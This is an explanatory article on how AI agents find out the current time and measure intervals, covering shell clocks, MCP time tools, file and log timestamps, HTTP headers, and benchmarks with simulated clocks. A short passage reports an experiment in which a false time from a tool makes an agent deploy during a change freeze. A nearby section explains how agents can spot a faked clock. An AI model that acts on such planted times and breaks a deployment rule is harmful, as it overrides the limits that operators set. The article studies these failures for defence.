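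JavaScript's `Date.now()` returns Unix time in milliseconds, while Python's `time.time()` returns it in seconds. An agent that reads milliseconds as seconds gets a date tens of thousands of years in the future, which is easy to notice.

An agent may need permission to run any of these. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before running shell commands, except for a built-in set of read-only ones. In auto mode, the default on several paid plans, a classifier makes most of these decisions. A developer can also start a subagent without the shell tool, and it then cannot run `date`.

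### Clock tools and screenshots

A chat agent without a shell can still have a clock tool. Open WebUI provides one, `get_current_timestamp`, but only to models with native function calling, which can write tool calls in a format the software executes. A second tool, `calculate_timestamp`, does date arithmetic. If a user asks for the notes she wrote last Tuesday, the agent can calculate the date and then search for notes from that day.

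OpenClaw writes times in the context in the user's configured time zone, or in the host computer's if none is configured. Its status tool, `session_status`, presumably follows the same rule.

The project behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, publishes a small time server called *Time MCP Server*. In the January 2026 release, the agent had to name a time zone, such as `Europe/Warsaw`, and got the time to the second with its UTC offset. In a newer version, the time zone is optional and defaults to that of the computer running the server. In a Docker container, the server can't detect the host's time zone, so it uses UTC unless someone configures another.

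The server also converts times between zones, which is easy to get wrong. An example in the January documentation put New York and Tokyo 13 hours apart on January 1, when they are 14 hours apart. The newer documentation corrects this. The newer server also handles the hour that repeats when clocks go back. For 01:30 in New York on November 3, 2024, it returns both possible conversions. A separate server, *time-mcp*, can compare the local clock with a time server on the network and report the difference.

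Agents that operate a computer through screenshots can read the clock on the desktop. It usually omits the seconds and the time zone, and full-screen programs may hide it. The digits are also small and can become hard to read when a scaffold shrinks the image, which scaffolds often do. Claude Code, for example, resizes large images to fit the model's limits, and Anthropic suggests cropping an image if the model misses fine detail.

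| Clock | Usual resolution | Default time zone | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | Second | The machine's, labelled | Shell |
| Python `datetime.now()` | Microsecond | The machine's, unlabelled | A way to run Python |
| JavaScript `Date.now()` | Millisecond | None (Unix time) | A way to run JavaScript |
| Open WebUI `get_current_timestamp` | Second | UTC | Native function calling |
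| OpenClaw `session_status` | Minute (January 2026) | Presumably the user's, or else the host's | Access to the tool |
| MCP time server | Second | The server's, in the newer version | An installed server |
| Desktop clock | Minute | The desktop's, usually unlabelled | Screenshots and a model that reads images |

The tianpan.co blog post *When the Clock Is a Tool* argues, without measurements, that an agent whose system prompt gives the day as Monday has little reason to check any of these clocks.

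### Measuring an interval

An agent can measure an interval by reading a clock twice and subtracting, provided it took the first reading when the interval began. The clock's resolution limits the precision of the result. If a desktop clock shows 14:03 and then 14:04, the two readings could be anywhere from one second to almost two minutes apart.

The agent also has to take the readings close to the event. Suppose it wants to time `npm test`, which takes 2.4 seconds. If it runs `date`, the tests and `date` again as three separate tool calls, the measured interval includes the time the model takes to write the second and third calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, and found that the model took a median of 5.7 seconds to generate its output. Two such delays would typically bring the measurement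 to about 14 seconds. The agent can avoid this error by putting all three commands in one call, or by running `time npm test`, which prints the duration.

In Claude Code, an agent can't keep the first clock reading in a shell variable, because each command runs in a separate process and variables don't carry over. Shell arithmetic can treat the missing variable as zero, so subtracting it from the current Unix time can give an interval of almost 57 years. The agent can instead print the first reading, which puts it in the context, or save it to a file.

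Codex automatically includes a line in its command results that starts with `Wall time:` and gives a duration in seconds. This covers the time the command ran but not the overhead around it, such as waiting for approval and starting the shell. SyFI's *TraceLab* puts the median overhead at 0.16 seconds across 338,000 calls in a larger version of the same dataset. The overhead was more than 10 seconds for one call in a hundred, and it made up more than a fifth of the total time spent on tool calls.

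An agent that adds up these lines will therefore underestimate how long it has been working. The sum also leaves out the time the model spends generating text, which Zhu and colleagues found to be 41% of the time between a user's request and the final answer.

### Commands that run for minutes

Scaffolds limit how long they wait for a command to finish, because a stuck command could otherwise block the agent indefinitely. The agent can learn something about the time from what happens when a command reaches that limit.

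*Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex waits about one second by default for a command to finish. After that, the command continues in the background and the agent checks on it with the `write_stdin` tool. A build that takes several minutes may therefore first come back with a wall time of about one second. To find a command's full runtime, an agent has to follow it from the first call to the last check, as the researchers did. In SyFI's data, the reported time averages about 0.8 seconds for calls that start a command and 20 seconds for `write_stdin` calls.

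Claude Code waits longer for a command to finish, two minutes by default and up to ten if the agent requests it. When the time runs out, the scaffold usually moves the command to the background and returns a message such as "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout and was moved to the background". From this message, the agent can infer that at least two minutes have passed without checking a clock.

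In OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, a command that is still running after 10 seconds moves to the background, and the scaffold kills it after 30 minutes unless the agent or user has chosen another limit. The agent can end its turn in the meantime. When the command finishes, OpenClaw by default starts a new turn with a message that includes the exit code, the duration and the end of the output. If the agent is busy, the message waits. The duration is still correct when the agent reads it, but it doesn't show how long ago the command finished.

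### Sleeping and scheduled wake-ups

The simplest way for an agent to wait five minutes is to run `sleep 300`, but in Claude Code this only works with a longer timeout. Claude Code normally moves a command to the background when it reaches the default two-minute timeout, but it stops commands that start with `sleep`. An agent that overlooks the timeout will think five minutes have passed when only two have.

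A foreground sleep must end within ten minutes, even with the longest standard timeout, so waiting an hour this way takes at least seven sleeps, with a model call after each. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced the Monitor tool, which runs a script in the background and adds each line of its output to the conversation, so the agent no longer needs a sleep loop to keep its turn open. A script that printed the time every ten minutes would give the agent something close to a running clock, though each reading would require a model call.

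OpenClaw's developers recommend a single background command for a one-time wait. The command loops until a condition is met, such as a build finishing, and then exits, which wakes the agent. The developers tell agents to use the scheduler for reminders and recurring jobs.

A sleep also counts from when the command runs. If a user asks an agent to check something in ten minutes, and the agent spends 40 seconds on other work before running `sleep 600`, it will check 40 seconds late. The add-on *pi-unified-exec* avoids this with an option to wait until an absolute UTC time. Its ordinary waits end after at most 290 seconds.

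With a scheduled wake-up, the scaffold tracks the time and calls the model at the scheduled moment. Claude Code's `ScheduleWakeup` tool lets an agent in a repeating task choose when to run next, from one minute to one hour later. For fixed times, Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a scheduler with one-minute precision that uses the local time zone.

These wake-ups can be early or late:

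- A one-time reminder set for 15:00 may arrive up to 90 seconds early. Anthropic shifts the times so that sessions everywhere don't contact its servers at the same moment.
- An hourly task set for the start of the hour may run as late as half past. A differently worded version of the page, also from Anthropic, exempts tasks that run every five minutes from this delay.
- If the agent is busy, the wake-up waits until the current turn ends. If it misses several in that time, it gets only one.

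An agent that wakes for a 15:00 reminder should check the clock before it assumes a market has closed or a meeting has begun. It also can't measure time by counting wake-ups, because twelve wake-ups on a five-minute schedule could cover much more than an hour if the agent was busy for part of that time.

### Why a reading is already old

Suppose an agent has to submit a file by 14:30:00 UTC. It runs `date` with millisecond precision and gets `14:29:45.412`. With more than 14 seconds left, it decides to submit, but the model takes 20 seconds to produce the command, so the agent misses the deadline.

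The table breaks down the delay, using figures for Codex where they exist. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex takes 3.1 seconds per step to produce its first token, and report a median speed of 61.3 tokens per second after that. At this speed, Codex could produce about 1,036 tokens in the other 16.9 seconds. The split between reasoning and the command is an assumption, as is the even split of the 0.16-second tool overhead.

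| Step | Delay | Time when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| `date` reads the clock | 0 | 14:29:45.412 |
| The result returns to the scaffold | 0.08 s | 14:29:45.492 |
| The request queues and the server processes the context | 3.10 s | 14:29:48.592 |
| The model reasons (950 tokens) | 15.50 s | 14:30:04.092 |
| The model writes the command (86 tokens) | 1.40 s | 14:30:05.492 |
| The scaffold starts the command | 0.08 s | 14:30:05.572 |

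The command starts more than five seconds after the deadline. The reading is precise to a millisecond but 20 seconds old when the agent acts on it, so a clock that showed only whole seconds would have been just as useful. Most of the delay comes from the agent's reasoning, some of which may be about whether there is enough time.

Twenty seconds is slow but not unusual. In Zhu and colleagues' data, one generation in ten took longer than 22.2 seconds, and one in a hundred took longer than 1.4 minutes. Delays also tend to grow during a session. As the context expanded from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, Codex's median wait for the first token rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, and its output slowed.

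Waiting for approval can add a much longer delay. Permission prompts in Claude Code never expire, so if the user has gone to lunch, the command may start an hour after the model wrote it.

Readings from earlier steps are older still. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average step took about 28 seconds, including tool calls, so a reading from ten steps ago is typically several minutes old.

The agent can avoid most of the problem by putting the clock check inside the command:

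```
[ "$(date +%s)" -lt 1791297000 ] && ./submit.sh
```

The number is the Unix time of the deadline. The shell reads the clock and starts the submission only if time is left, so the reading is milliseconds old when the shell uses it. The check is equally accurate whether the model takes 20 seconds or an hour to write the line. The model may still miss the deadline, but it won't submit the file late without noticing.

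### Chat agents without tools

A chat agent with no tools can't get a newer clock reading than the one in its context while it writes an answer, and it can't measure how long the answer takes.

It can't wait either. If a user asks it to tell her when ten minutes are up, it can only reply immediately, because nothing calls the model again until she sends another message.

A clock tool lets the agent look up the time while answering, but the agent still needs a scheduler to start a turn at a chosen moment. A tool that runs Python can provide both a clock and short sleeps. If its clock is set to UTC, as it may be, the agent also has to find out where the user is before it can tell her the local time.

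## What do files, logs and web responses reveal about the time?

An agent can often infer the time even if it has no clock tool and its prompt contains no date, because most software records when it saves or sends something. The agent has to work out which event each timestamp marks.

A timestamped record gives a lower limit for the current time. If the newest line in a log is from 14:20 on October 6, it must now be that time or later, as long as the clock that stamped the line was right. A busy web server may add several lines a second, which makes its log almost as good as a clock, but the newest line in a monthly backup's log can be weeks old.

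### The times stored with a file

Linux stores at least three times with each file. Arch Linux's *inode(7)* explains what changes them:

- The modification time changes when a program writes to the file. A folder's modification time changes when someone creates or deletes a file in it.
- The access time changes when a program reads the file.
- The status-change time changes when a program writes to the file or alters information about it, such as its owner or permissions.

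Some file systems also keep a birth time, which is set when the file is created and doesn't change afterward. Renaming a file changes only its status-change time, according to GNU's *File timestamps*.

A file's access time is the least useful of its timestamps for an agent. Many systems delay updating it or don't update it at all, because otherwise every read would cause a write to the disk. Even where it is accurate, an agent that reads the file replaces the old time with a new one.

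The file system stores all these times as Unix time. Ext4, XFS and Btrfs, three common Linux file systems, store them to the nanosecond, while the older ext2 and ext3 keep only whole seconds. The times usually come from the machine's own clock, but on a network drive they may come from the file server's. If the server's clock is a few seconds ahead, a file the agent has just saved will have a timestamp later than the current time on the agent's machine.

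### Reading a directory listing

Agents mostly see file times in the output of `ls -l`, which shows the modification time. The variant `ls -lc` shows the status-change time, and `ls -lu` shows the access time, as Linuxtopia's *Timestamps* explains.

According to GNU's *Formatting file timestamps*, the default format shows the date and the time to the minute for a file from the last six months, such as `Mar 30 23:45`. For an older file, it shows the year instead of the time, as in `Mar 30  2020`. Neither form includes the time zone.

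Suppose an agent lists two files it wrote during a task:

```
Oct  6 21:41  parser.py
Oct  6 21:58  results.txt
```

The listing leaves out the seconds. The agent last saved `parser.py` at some moment between 21:41:00 and 21:42:00, and `results.txt` between 21:58:00 and 21:59:00. The limits on the interval are therefore

shortest: 21:58:00 − 21:42:00 = 16 minutes

longest: 21:59:00 − 21:41:00 = 18 minutes.

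The two printed times are 17 minutes apart, but the actual difference could be up to a minute more or less. That error hardly matters in a task that takes hours, but it makes the listing useless for timing a ten-second test. The `--full-time` option, described in GNU's *What information is listed*, prints the times in full.

The interval also covers only the time between the two files' last saves. If the agent started writing `parser.py` at 21:20, the listing doesn't show the 21 minutes before 21:41. The agent could recover that time from an earlier listing if one is still in its context.

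The date format in `ls` output also gives a clue to the current time. `ls` prints the year, as in `Mar 30  2026`, when a file's timestamp is more than about six months old or in the future. Unless that timestamp is in the future, the machine's clock must be set to late September 2026 or later. An agent has to know the six-month rule to work this out, but it can get the time more easily by saving an empty file and listing it.

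### Copies, archives and checkouts

A file's modification time can be years older than its arrival on the machine. It depends on how the file got there.

| What happens to the file | Modification time afterwards | Status-change time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An agent edits it | Time of the edit | Time of the edit |
| Someone renames it | Unchanged | Time of the renaming |
| `cp` copies it | Time of the copy | Time of the copy |
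| `cp -p` copies it | Same as the original's | Time of the copy |
| `tar` unpacks it from an archive | The time stored in the archive | Time of unpacking |
| Git writes it during a clone or checkout | Time of the clone or checkout | Time of the clone or checkout |
| It comes with a container image | The time stored in the image | When the host unpacked the image |

Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, doesn't store modification times. When someone clones a ten-year-old project today, every file gets today's date. This date is misleading about the age of the code, but if the scaffold cloned the project just before the session, the files the agent hasn't touched show roughly when the session began. When someone switches to another branch, Git rewrites only the files that differ, so those files get the time of the switch while the rest keep their earlier times.

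A container image, by contrast, is a stack of archives whose files keep the timestamps they had when someone built the image, perhaps months ago. An agent that takes the newest of these timestamps for today's date will be behind by the age of the image.

An installed program's timestamps can show both when it was built and when it was installed. *Understanding Unix filesystem timestamps* lists the times of the `ls` program on an Arch Linux machine. Its modification time is April 17, 2022, at 20:21:13, but its status-change and birth times are April 21, at 22:11:19. This is probably because someone built the program on the 17th and the machine's owner installed it four days later. The modification time has nine zeros after the decimal point, while the status-change time doesn't, which suggests that the package stored only whole seconds.

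These differences can affect an agent's work as well as its sense of time. The build program `make` rebuilds a file if its source has a later modification time. If an agent restores an old version of a source file from an archive, and the restored file's modification time is earlier than the compiled program's, `make` doesn't rebuild the program. The agent then tests the version it meant to replace and gets no error message.

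Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran into a related problem when they graded agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new version from scratch. Their software dated every submitted file January 1, 1970, the zero point of Unix time. Many agents had packaged their programs into a single zip file with Python's `zipapp`. The zip format can't represent dates before 1980, so `zipapp` rejects files with earlier dates. In the first round of grading, 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero.

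The agents didn't cause the problem and couldn't have noticed it, because the files got their new date only on submission. ProgramBench's original software keeps each file's own date. The researchers regraded the submissions with every file dated January 1, 2000. Without that correction, an arbitrary date would have made almost a third of the submissions look like programming failures.

A 1970 date on a file usually means that some software reset the time or never had one. Midnight UTC on January 1, 1970 appears as December 31, 1969 on a machine set to New York time. Some image builders set every file to a fixed date so that the same input always produces an identical image. Users can also set a file's modification time with the `touch` command, but they can't choose its status-change time that way unless they change the machine's clock.

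### Logs, builds and test results

A typical log line starts with the time it was written. Some logs use full ISO 8601 timestamps, but lines in the traditional Linux system log start with a timestamp like `Oct  6 21:41:07`, which has no year or time zone. Timestamps in the kernel's log are in seconds since the machine started.

An agent that combines timestamps from different sources can make large mistakes. Suppose an application on a laptop in Berlin logs an error at 21:41 local time, and an agent in a container on the same laptop saves its fix 17 minutes later. The container runs on UTC, so `ls` shows 19:58 for the fix. An agent that ignores the time zones will place the fix an hour and 43 minutes before the error or, if it assumes the fix was saved the next day, more than 22 hours after it.

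Build and test programs often print durations, such as "Finished in 2.34s". These need no time zone and stay correct however late the agent reads them. But a test program usually starts timing only after it has started up, so the duration it prints can be shorter than the time the agent waited. When tests run in parallel, their individual durations can add up to more than the elapsed time, as when four 30-second tests finish in about 30 seconds. A build that finishes in 0.1 seconds because nothing has changed is a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

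### Commits, processes and database rows

Each Git commit, a saved set of changes, has two dates. The author date is when someone first made the change, and the committer date is when someone created the commit in its present form. If a developer commits a fix on Monday and moves it onto a newer version of the project on Thursday, the author date stays Monday but the committer date becomes Thursday.

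By default, `git log` shows only the author date, to the second and with the UTC offset, but its `--since` option filters by the committer date. An agent that asks for commits since Wednesday can therefore get a fix that was written on Monday and committed later in the week, with only Monday's date beside it. `git log --format=fuller` shows both dates. Both normally come from the clock of the machine that made the commit, and users can set either by hand.

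A process list shows when each running program started. In the output of `ps aux`, the START column gives the clock time for a program that started today but only the date for an older one. The neighbouring TIME column gives the processor time a program has used, not the time since it started, so a server that has waited six hours for requests may show two seconds. `ps -o etime` gives the elapsed time. In a container, the elapsed time of process 1 shows how long the container has been running, which may be close to the length of the agent's session.

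Database tables often have columns such as `created_at` and `updated_at`, whose meaning depends on the database and the application. In PostgreSQL, the function `now()` returns the start time of the current transaction, a group of changes that the database saves together. If a 20-minute import runs in one transaction and uses `now()` for each row, all the rows get the same time. SQLite's `CURRENT_TIMESTAMP` gives the time in UTC but doesn't include a time zone label. An `updated_at` value may also be wrong if a developer changed the row by hand without updating the time.

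### Times in web responses

A web server sends headers, short lines of information about the response, before the content of a page. Four of these headers contain or imply a time.

| Header | What it gives | What an agent might mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| `Date` | When the original server generated the response | The current time |
| `Last-Modified` | When the content last changed, according to the server | The date of publication |
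| `Age` | Estimated seconds since the original server generated or confirmed the response | The age of the content |
| `Expires` | When a cache should start treating the response as out of date | The date when the information stops being true |

*HTTP Semantics* (edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for the web's main protocol, sets the rules for the `Date` header. *DATE-HEADER*, a test for web servers, quotes the main rule, that a server with a clock must send the header with successful responses, redirections and errors caused by the request. The header is optional for server errors. The time is in UTC, although the header uses the older abbreviation GMT, as *DATE-FORMAT* explains.

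`Last-Modified` often comes from a file's modification time, so it has the same weaknesses. If a website's owner publishes it from a fresh Git clone, a page written in 2019 can get today's date.

All four headers have a resolution of one second. This is good enough for most purposes, but caches can make the `Date` header wrong by much more. A cache is a store of earlier responses, which may be on the user's machine, in a company network or with a service that delivers pages for the website. When a cache answers a request, it keeps the original `Date`, according to http.dev. Suppose an agent gets these headers:

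```
Date: Tue, 06 Oct 2026 14:20:00 GMT
Age: 585
Last-Modified: Mon, 05 Oct 2026 08:00:00 GMT
Cache-Control: max-age=3600
```

An agent that takes `Date` for the current time will be almost ten minutes behind. RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching*, the current standard for web caches, explains how the cache calculates the age:

age = age on arrival + time from request to response + time in the cache.

If the cache got the page directly from the original server after a one-second wait and has stored it for 584 seconds, the age is 0 + 1 + 584 = 585 seconds. The agent can add this to the date:

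current time ≈ 14:20:00 + 9 min 45 s = 14:29:45 UTC.

The calculation uses the cache's clock only to measure intervals, so it works even if that clock shows the wrong time of day. The result still depends on the original server's clock being right. That clock is usually independent of the one on the agent's machine, so the result is a useful check on the agent's clock.

The method fails if a cache leaves out the `Age` header. Under the standard, a missing `Age` doesn't prove that the response came directly from the origin server. Without it, the agent can tell a new response from an old one only by comparing the headers with another clock.

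A small `Age` doesn't prove that the content is new either. When a stored copy gets too old, the cache can check with the original server whether the page has changed. If it hasn't, the server sends a short confirmation with new headers, and the age restarts from zero even if the text is years old.

In the example, `max-age=3600` lets the cache reuse the page for an hour. Some responses use `Expires` instead, but caches must ignore it when `max-age` is present, according to the standard, as quoted in freenginx's *Cache*. If a response has neither, the cache may estimate how long to keep it, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that hasn't changed for 30 days can then stay in the cache for three days. An agent watching such a page for an announcement could miss it for three days, even if it checks every minute. The agent can avoid this by sending `Cache-Control: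 no-cache` with its request to ask caches to check with the original server first.

### What the agent gets to read

An agent with a shell can see the headers by running `curl -I`, which prints them without the page, or `curl -i`, which prints both. Python code written by an agent can also read the headers, but they enter the agent's context only if the code prints them.

Tools made for reading web pages usually discard the headers. Claude Code's WebFetch tool converts a page to plain formatted text, has a smaller model answer a question about it, and returns the answer. The agent learns a date from the page only if that answer includes it. The tool has also kept its own copies of pages for 15 minutes, so a repeated fetch can return old text without an `Age` header to show how old it is. An agent that works from screenshots sees what a person would see on the page, which doesn't include the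 headers.

The text of an article usually includes a publication date and sometimes the date of an update, but many pages have neither. A copyright year at the bottom of a page may come from a clock, or nobody may have changed it for years. Announcements of upcoming events are also weak evidence of the current date, because they often stay online after the event.

Relative dates cause the most trouble when a page comes from a cache. If the server wrote "5 minutes ago" into the page above, the event was almost 15 minutes old when the agent fetched the page. Sites that calculate the phrase in the visitor's browser avoid this error, but an agent that fetches only their raw pages may get no date.

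### The time cues in AgentTime's transcripts

Agents in real sessions come across many of these cues. For AgentTime, their benchmark of how well agents judge and control their working time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched the logs of Claude Code and Codex sessions. Every log contained evidence about the time. They found three types, and each session had at least one:

- durations of tool calls, such as test results that end in "Finished in 2.34s"
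- absolute timestamps from directory listings, Git history, build logs and files the agent had created
- remarks in the model's own reasoning, such as "this should take about ten minutes"

The remarks are much weaker evidence than the durations and timestamps. A model's prediction that a step will take ten minutes is not a measurement, and if the model later treats that guess as a record, it will repeat any error in it.

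Many agents searched their transcripts for clock readings. The researchers don't report how many did this or how often each type of cue appeared, so it's unclear whether a typical session contains a full series of timestamps or only a few durations. The list of cues comes from an appendix on preliminary studies, which mostly used ProgramBench. Coding produces many listings and test results, and a chat agent without tools would see far fewer. ProgramBench also gives agents no internet access, which may be why the examples don't include web headers.

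Time cues are hard to separate from the rest of a session. To test agents' time estimates without them, the researchers had to remove the tools, the cues in the transcripts and the models' encrypted reasoning, which could have contained more cues.

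## What happens when a clock is wrong, simulated or disbelieved?

Two computers' clocks on the internet usually agree to within a few hundredths of a second, so if an agent has the time wrong by hours or days, the cause is more likely to be a stale date in the system prompt, a time zone mix-up, or a clock that someone changed on purpose. An agent can also have the right date in its context and reject it.

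### How closely clocks agree

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. If the crystal runs 20 parts per million too fast, which is a typical error, the clock gains

86,400 s × 0.00002 ≈ 1.7 s a day,

or almost a minute a month. Most computers therefore check their clocks regularly against a time server, using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer notes when it sends a request (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄). The server notes when it receives the request (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). If the network is equally fast in both directions, the server's clock is ahead by

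((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

If the four readings are 0, 50, 51 and 41 milliseconds, the server is ahead by (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 milliseconds. The messages spent 40 milliseconds on the network in total, and if all of it was in one direction, the result is off by 20 milliseconds. Errors of a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds are normal over the internet, while machines in one data centre can agree to within a millisecond.

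NTP software usually corrects a small error by running the clock slightly fast or slow for a while, and a large one by setting the clock in a single jump. If the clock jumps backward while a command is running, the command's measured duration can be negative.

A clock error of milliseconds can also reverse the recorded order of two events. Suppose two agents on separate machines claim the same task, and the first machine's clock is 30 milliseconds fast. The first agent claims the task at 14:00:00.000, but its machine stamps the claim 14:00:00.030. The second agent claims it 20 milliseconds later, and its machine correctly stamps the claim 14:00:00.020. A shared log sorted by timestamp puts the second claim first.

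Even with perfect clocks, two agents may both start the same task, because each sees its own claim immediately and the other's only after a network delay, so their contexts can show the claims in different orders. Models take seconds to generate a step, so claims this close together are rare between two agents but less rare among hundreds. The usual remedy is to have one database accept and number the claims. Agents can order messages by cause and effect, since a reply must come after its question whatever the timestamps show.

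### Time zones and daylight saving

Suppose a user in Tokyo asks an agent at 08:00 on Wednesday, October 7, what is on her calendar today. The server that filled in the system prompt runs on UTC, where it is still 23:00 on Tuesday, so the prompt gives the date as October 6. The agent requests that date from her calendar tool, which uses Tokyo time, and reads yesterday's appointments to her, even though every computer involved has the right time. The UTC date is wrong for Tokyo from midnight to 09:00, which is 37.5% of the day and includes the time when people are most likely to ask this question.

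Daylight saving can change the time difference between two cities during the year. Berlin is normally six hours ahead of New York. In 2026, Berlin's clocks go back on October 25 and New York's on November 1, so for the week in between the difference is five hours. An agent that assumes six hours will put a 10:00 New York call on October 28 in a Berlin user's calendar at 16:00, an hour after the call starts.

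Durations can be ambiguous on the night the clocks go back. A job in Berlin that starts at 01:30 on October 25 and ends at 02:30 may have run for one hour or two, because 02:30 occurs twice. Including a UTC offset in the timestamps removes the ambiguity. For future events, a place name such as `Europe/Berlin` is safer than an offset, because software can look up the rules for that date. The rules also change. Mexico abolished daylight saving in most of the country in 2022, so a container with older time-zone data will be an hour off in Mexico City every summer.

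### Paused machines

Operators can pause an agent's machine to save money and resume it hours later. A virtual machine's clock may continue from the time it was paused until the host or a time server corrects it. A container uses its host's clock, so `date` is right as soon as the container resumes.

The agent may get no notice of the pause on either kind of machine. If an operator pauses a container for three hours during `time npm test`, the command may report that the tests took three hours. That is the correct elapsed time, but an agent could conclude that its last edit made the tests extremely slow. An agent that suspects its clock is wrong can compare it with the `Date` header in a web server's response, but a cached response may carry an old date that makes a correct clock look fast.

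### Benchmarks with their own time

Some experimenters deliberately change an agent's clock. They may want every agent to start on the same date, or they may want to test a month of work without waiting a month.

The traditional solution is to keep agents away from the computer's clock. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) deals with an older type of agent, which programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It recommends that such agents get the time from the simulated environment and never read the system clock or use sleep functions. This is harder with a language-model agent that has a shell, because it writes its own commands and may run `date`.

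*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment from Apple that runs ordinary agent scaffolds on a simulated clock. The clock runs at normal speed while the agent is working or a background job needs it, and jumps to the next scheduled event when everything is idle. If a task starts at 09:00 on Monday and takes 12 minutes, and the next one is due at 09:00 on Tuesday, the clock skips 23 hours and 48 minutes. A month-long scenario therefore takes hours to run. The agents' own scheduled jobs also follow the simulated clock.

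To check that the jumps didn't distort results, Jung and colleagues compared SCLATE with the original software for GAIA-2, a benchmark with scheduled events. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran 50 scenarios seven times on each of three versions of the software, for 1,050 runs in all. Every scheduled event arrived on time in all three versions. An SCLATE run and an original run of the same scenario had different results about as often as two runs on the same version did.

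*FutureSim* (2026) replays past news and has agents forecast what happens next, so it must hide everything published after the simulated date. The agent can open only the folders of articles up to that date, and its news search tool caps the end date of every search. The sandbox also blocks access to the live web, including through commands such as `curl`. Hiding the machine's real date takes a separate step, such as intercepting its clock calls.

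Benchmarks also differ in whether a model's thinking uses up time. In SCLATE it does, because the clock runs while the agent is busy. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, the clock advances by set durations for actions and turns, however long the model takes to respond. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor websites, starts the scenario only when the agent's browser arrives, so a slow start doesn't count against the agent. It can also speed up events. At ten times the normal speed, an event due after an hour arrives after six minutes, but the model runs no faster, so 30 seconds of thinking uses up five minutes of the scenario.

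### How to fake a clock, and what gives it away

SCLATE changes the time with libfaketime, a small library that loads with a program, intercepts its requests for the time and returns a false value. The library can also change the clock's speed, according to Debian's *FAKETIME(1)*, the manual for a command that uses it. The setting `+5y x10` puts a program five years in the future and runs its clock at ten times normal speed.

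The altered speed may not carry over to child processes, because each can start with a fresh copy of the library. This matters for agents, which start a new process for almost every command. With `x10`, two `date` commands run a minute apart could show times that differ by one minute instead of ten.

Debian notes that the library also shifts the file times that a program sees. If a benchmark moves its clock forward by a day and the library applies the new shift to old files, a file saved on Monday could appear to have been saved on Tuesday.

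The library *libfaketime* doesn't work with statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of the functions it would have to intercept. Its documentation also lists programs written in Go and some versions of Java as incompatible. Many command-line tools for cloud services are written in Go, so an agent might run `date` and get the simulated year, 2024, then run one of these tools and get the real year, 2026.

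Linux time namespaces do not change the date. According to the Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)*, a namespace can shift only the monotonic clock and the boot-time clock, which includes suspended time. The kernel's developers left out the wall clock because of the complexity and extra work involved. The manual's example moves the monotonic clock forward by two days and the boot-time clock by seven. The readings below are 55 seconds apart.

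| Clock | Original namespace | New namespace |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock (UTC) | April 4, 2020, 08:36:41 | April 4, 2020, 08:37:37 |
| Monotonic | 15 h 38 min 58 s | 2 days 15 h 39 min 53 s |
| Boot-time | 21 h 17 min 13 s | 7 days 21 h 18 min 8 s |

An agent that runs `uptime` in the new namespace gets a wrong uptime of over a week, but `date` is still right. Measured intervals are also right, because a namespace adds a fixed offset to a clock and doesn't change its speed. The feature exists because a program's monotonic clock could otherwise jump when its container moved to a machine that had started at a different time.

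An agent can detect a faked clock by checking other sources. Linux keeps the machine's start time in the file `/proc/stat`, as Unix time, and the number of seconds since then in `/proc/uptime`. Adding the two gives the current time. The agent reads these as text files rather than through clock calls, so libfaketime doesn't alter them. Security certificates, web headers and recent software versions can also show that the real date is later than the faked one. To hide the time completely, an experimenter has to find and change every such cue.

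### False times in notes and tools

Someone can also deliberately give an agent a false time. Suppose a company has a change freeze, a period when nobody may release new software, and an agent has instructions not to deploy until the freeze ends. Anyone who can make the agent accept a date after the freeze can make it deploy too early.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports an experiment with this task and with the renewal of a security certificate. A false date in a note did not change the agent's decision in any of 30 runs, which the paper attributes to the model checking the clock. A false time from a tool misled the agent in all 15 runs. When the tool gave the true time in another 15 runs, the agent used the correct date, so the tool's answer determined what it did.

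With samples this small, a false note could still succeed in up to about one run in ten, but the difference between notes and tools is too large to be chance. The agents trusted the clock tool without checking it against a second source, which an agent without a shell often doesn't have.

### Which year does a model assume?

A model that isn't given a date tends to assume one close to the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two ways.

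The first uses verb tense. The researchers gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probabilities of the next word. A model should favour "was" or "were" for a past year and "is", "are" or "will" for the present or future. The model's assumed current year is the first for which the past forms are less likely than the present and future forms.

The test covered 13 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The year a model assumed differed from its training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. A model still in use two years after its cutoff can therefore be almost three years behind if nothing in the context corrects it.

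The second method is to ask for the current year directly, with ten different prompts. Base versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models always answered 2023, which was both the cutoff year and the most frequent year in those conversations.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers tried to change the year. A system prompt with a different year changed the models' direct answers in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted dates moved the year implied by tense to the target in one of eight models. Editing the models' weights could change either year, but not both together.

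An agent can therefore repeat the date in its system prompt correctly and still write about last month as if it were the future. But the models tested were fairly small open ones, and the grammar test is weak evidence of whether an agent will make a wrong decision. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models of 2026 for this mismatch.

### Models that reject the right date

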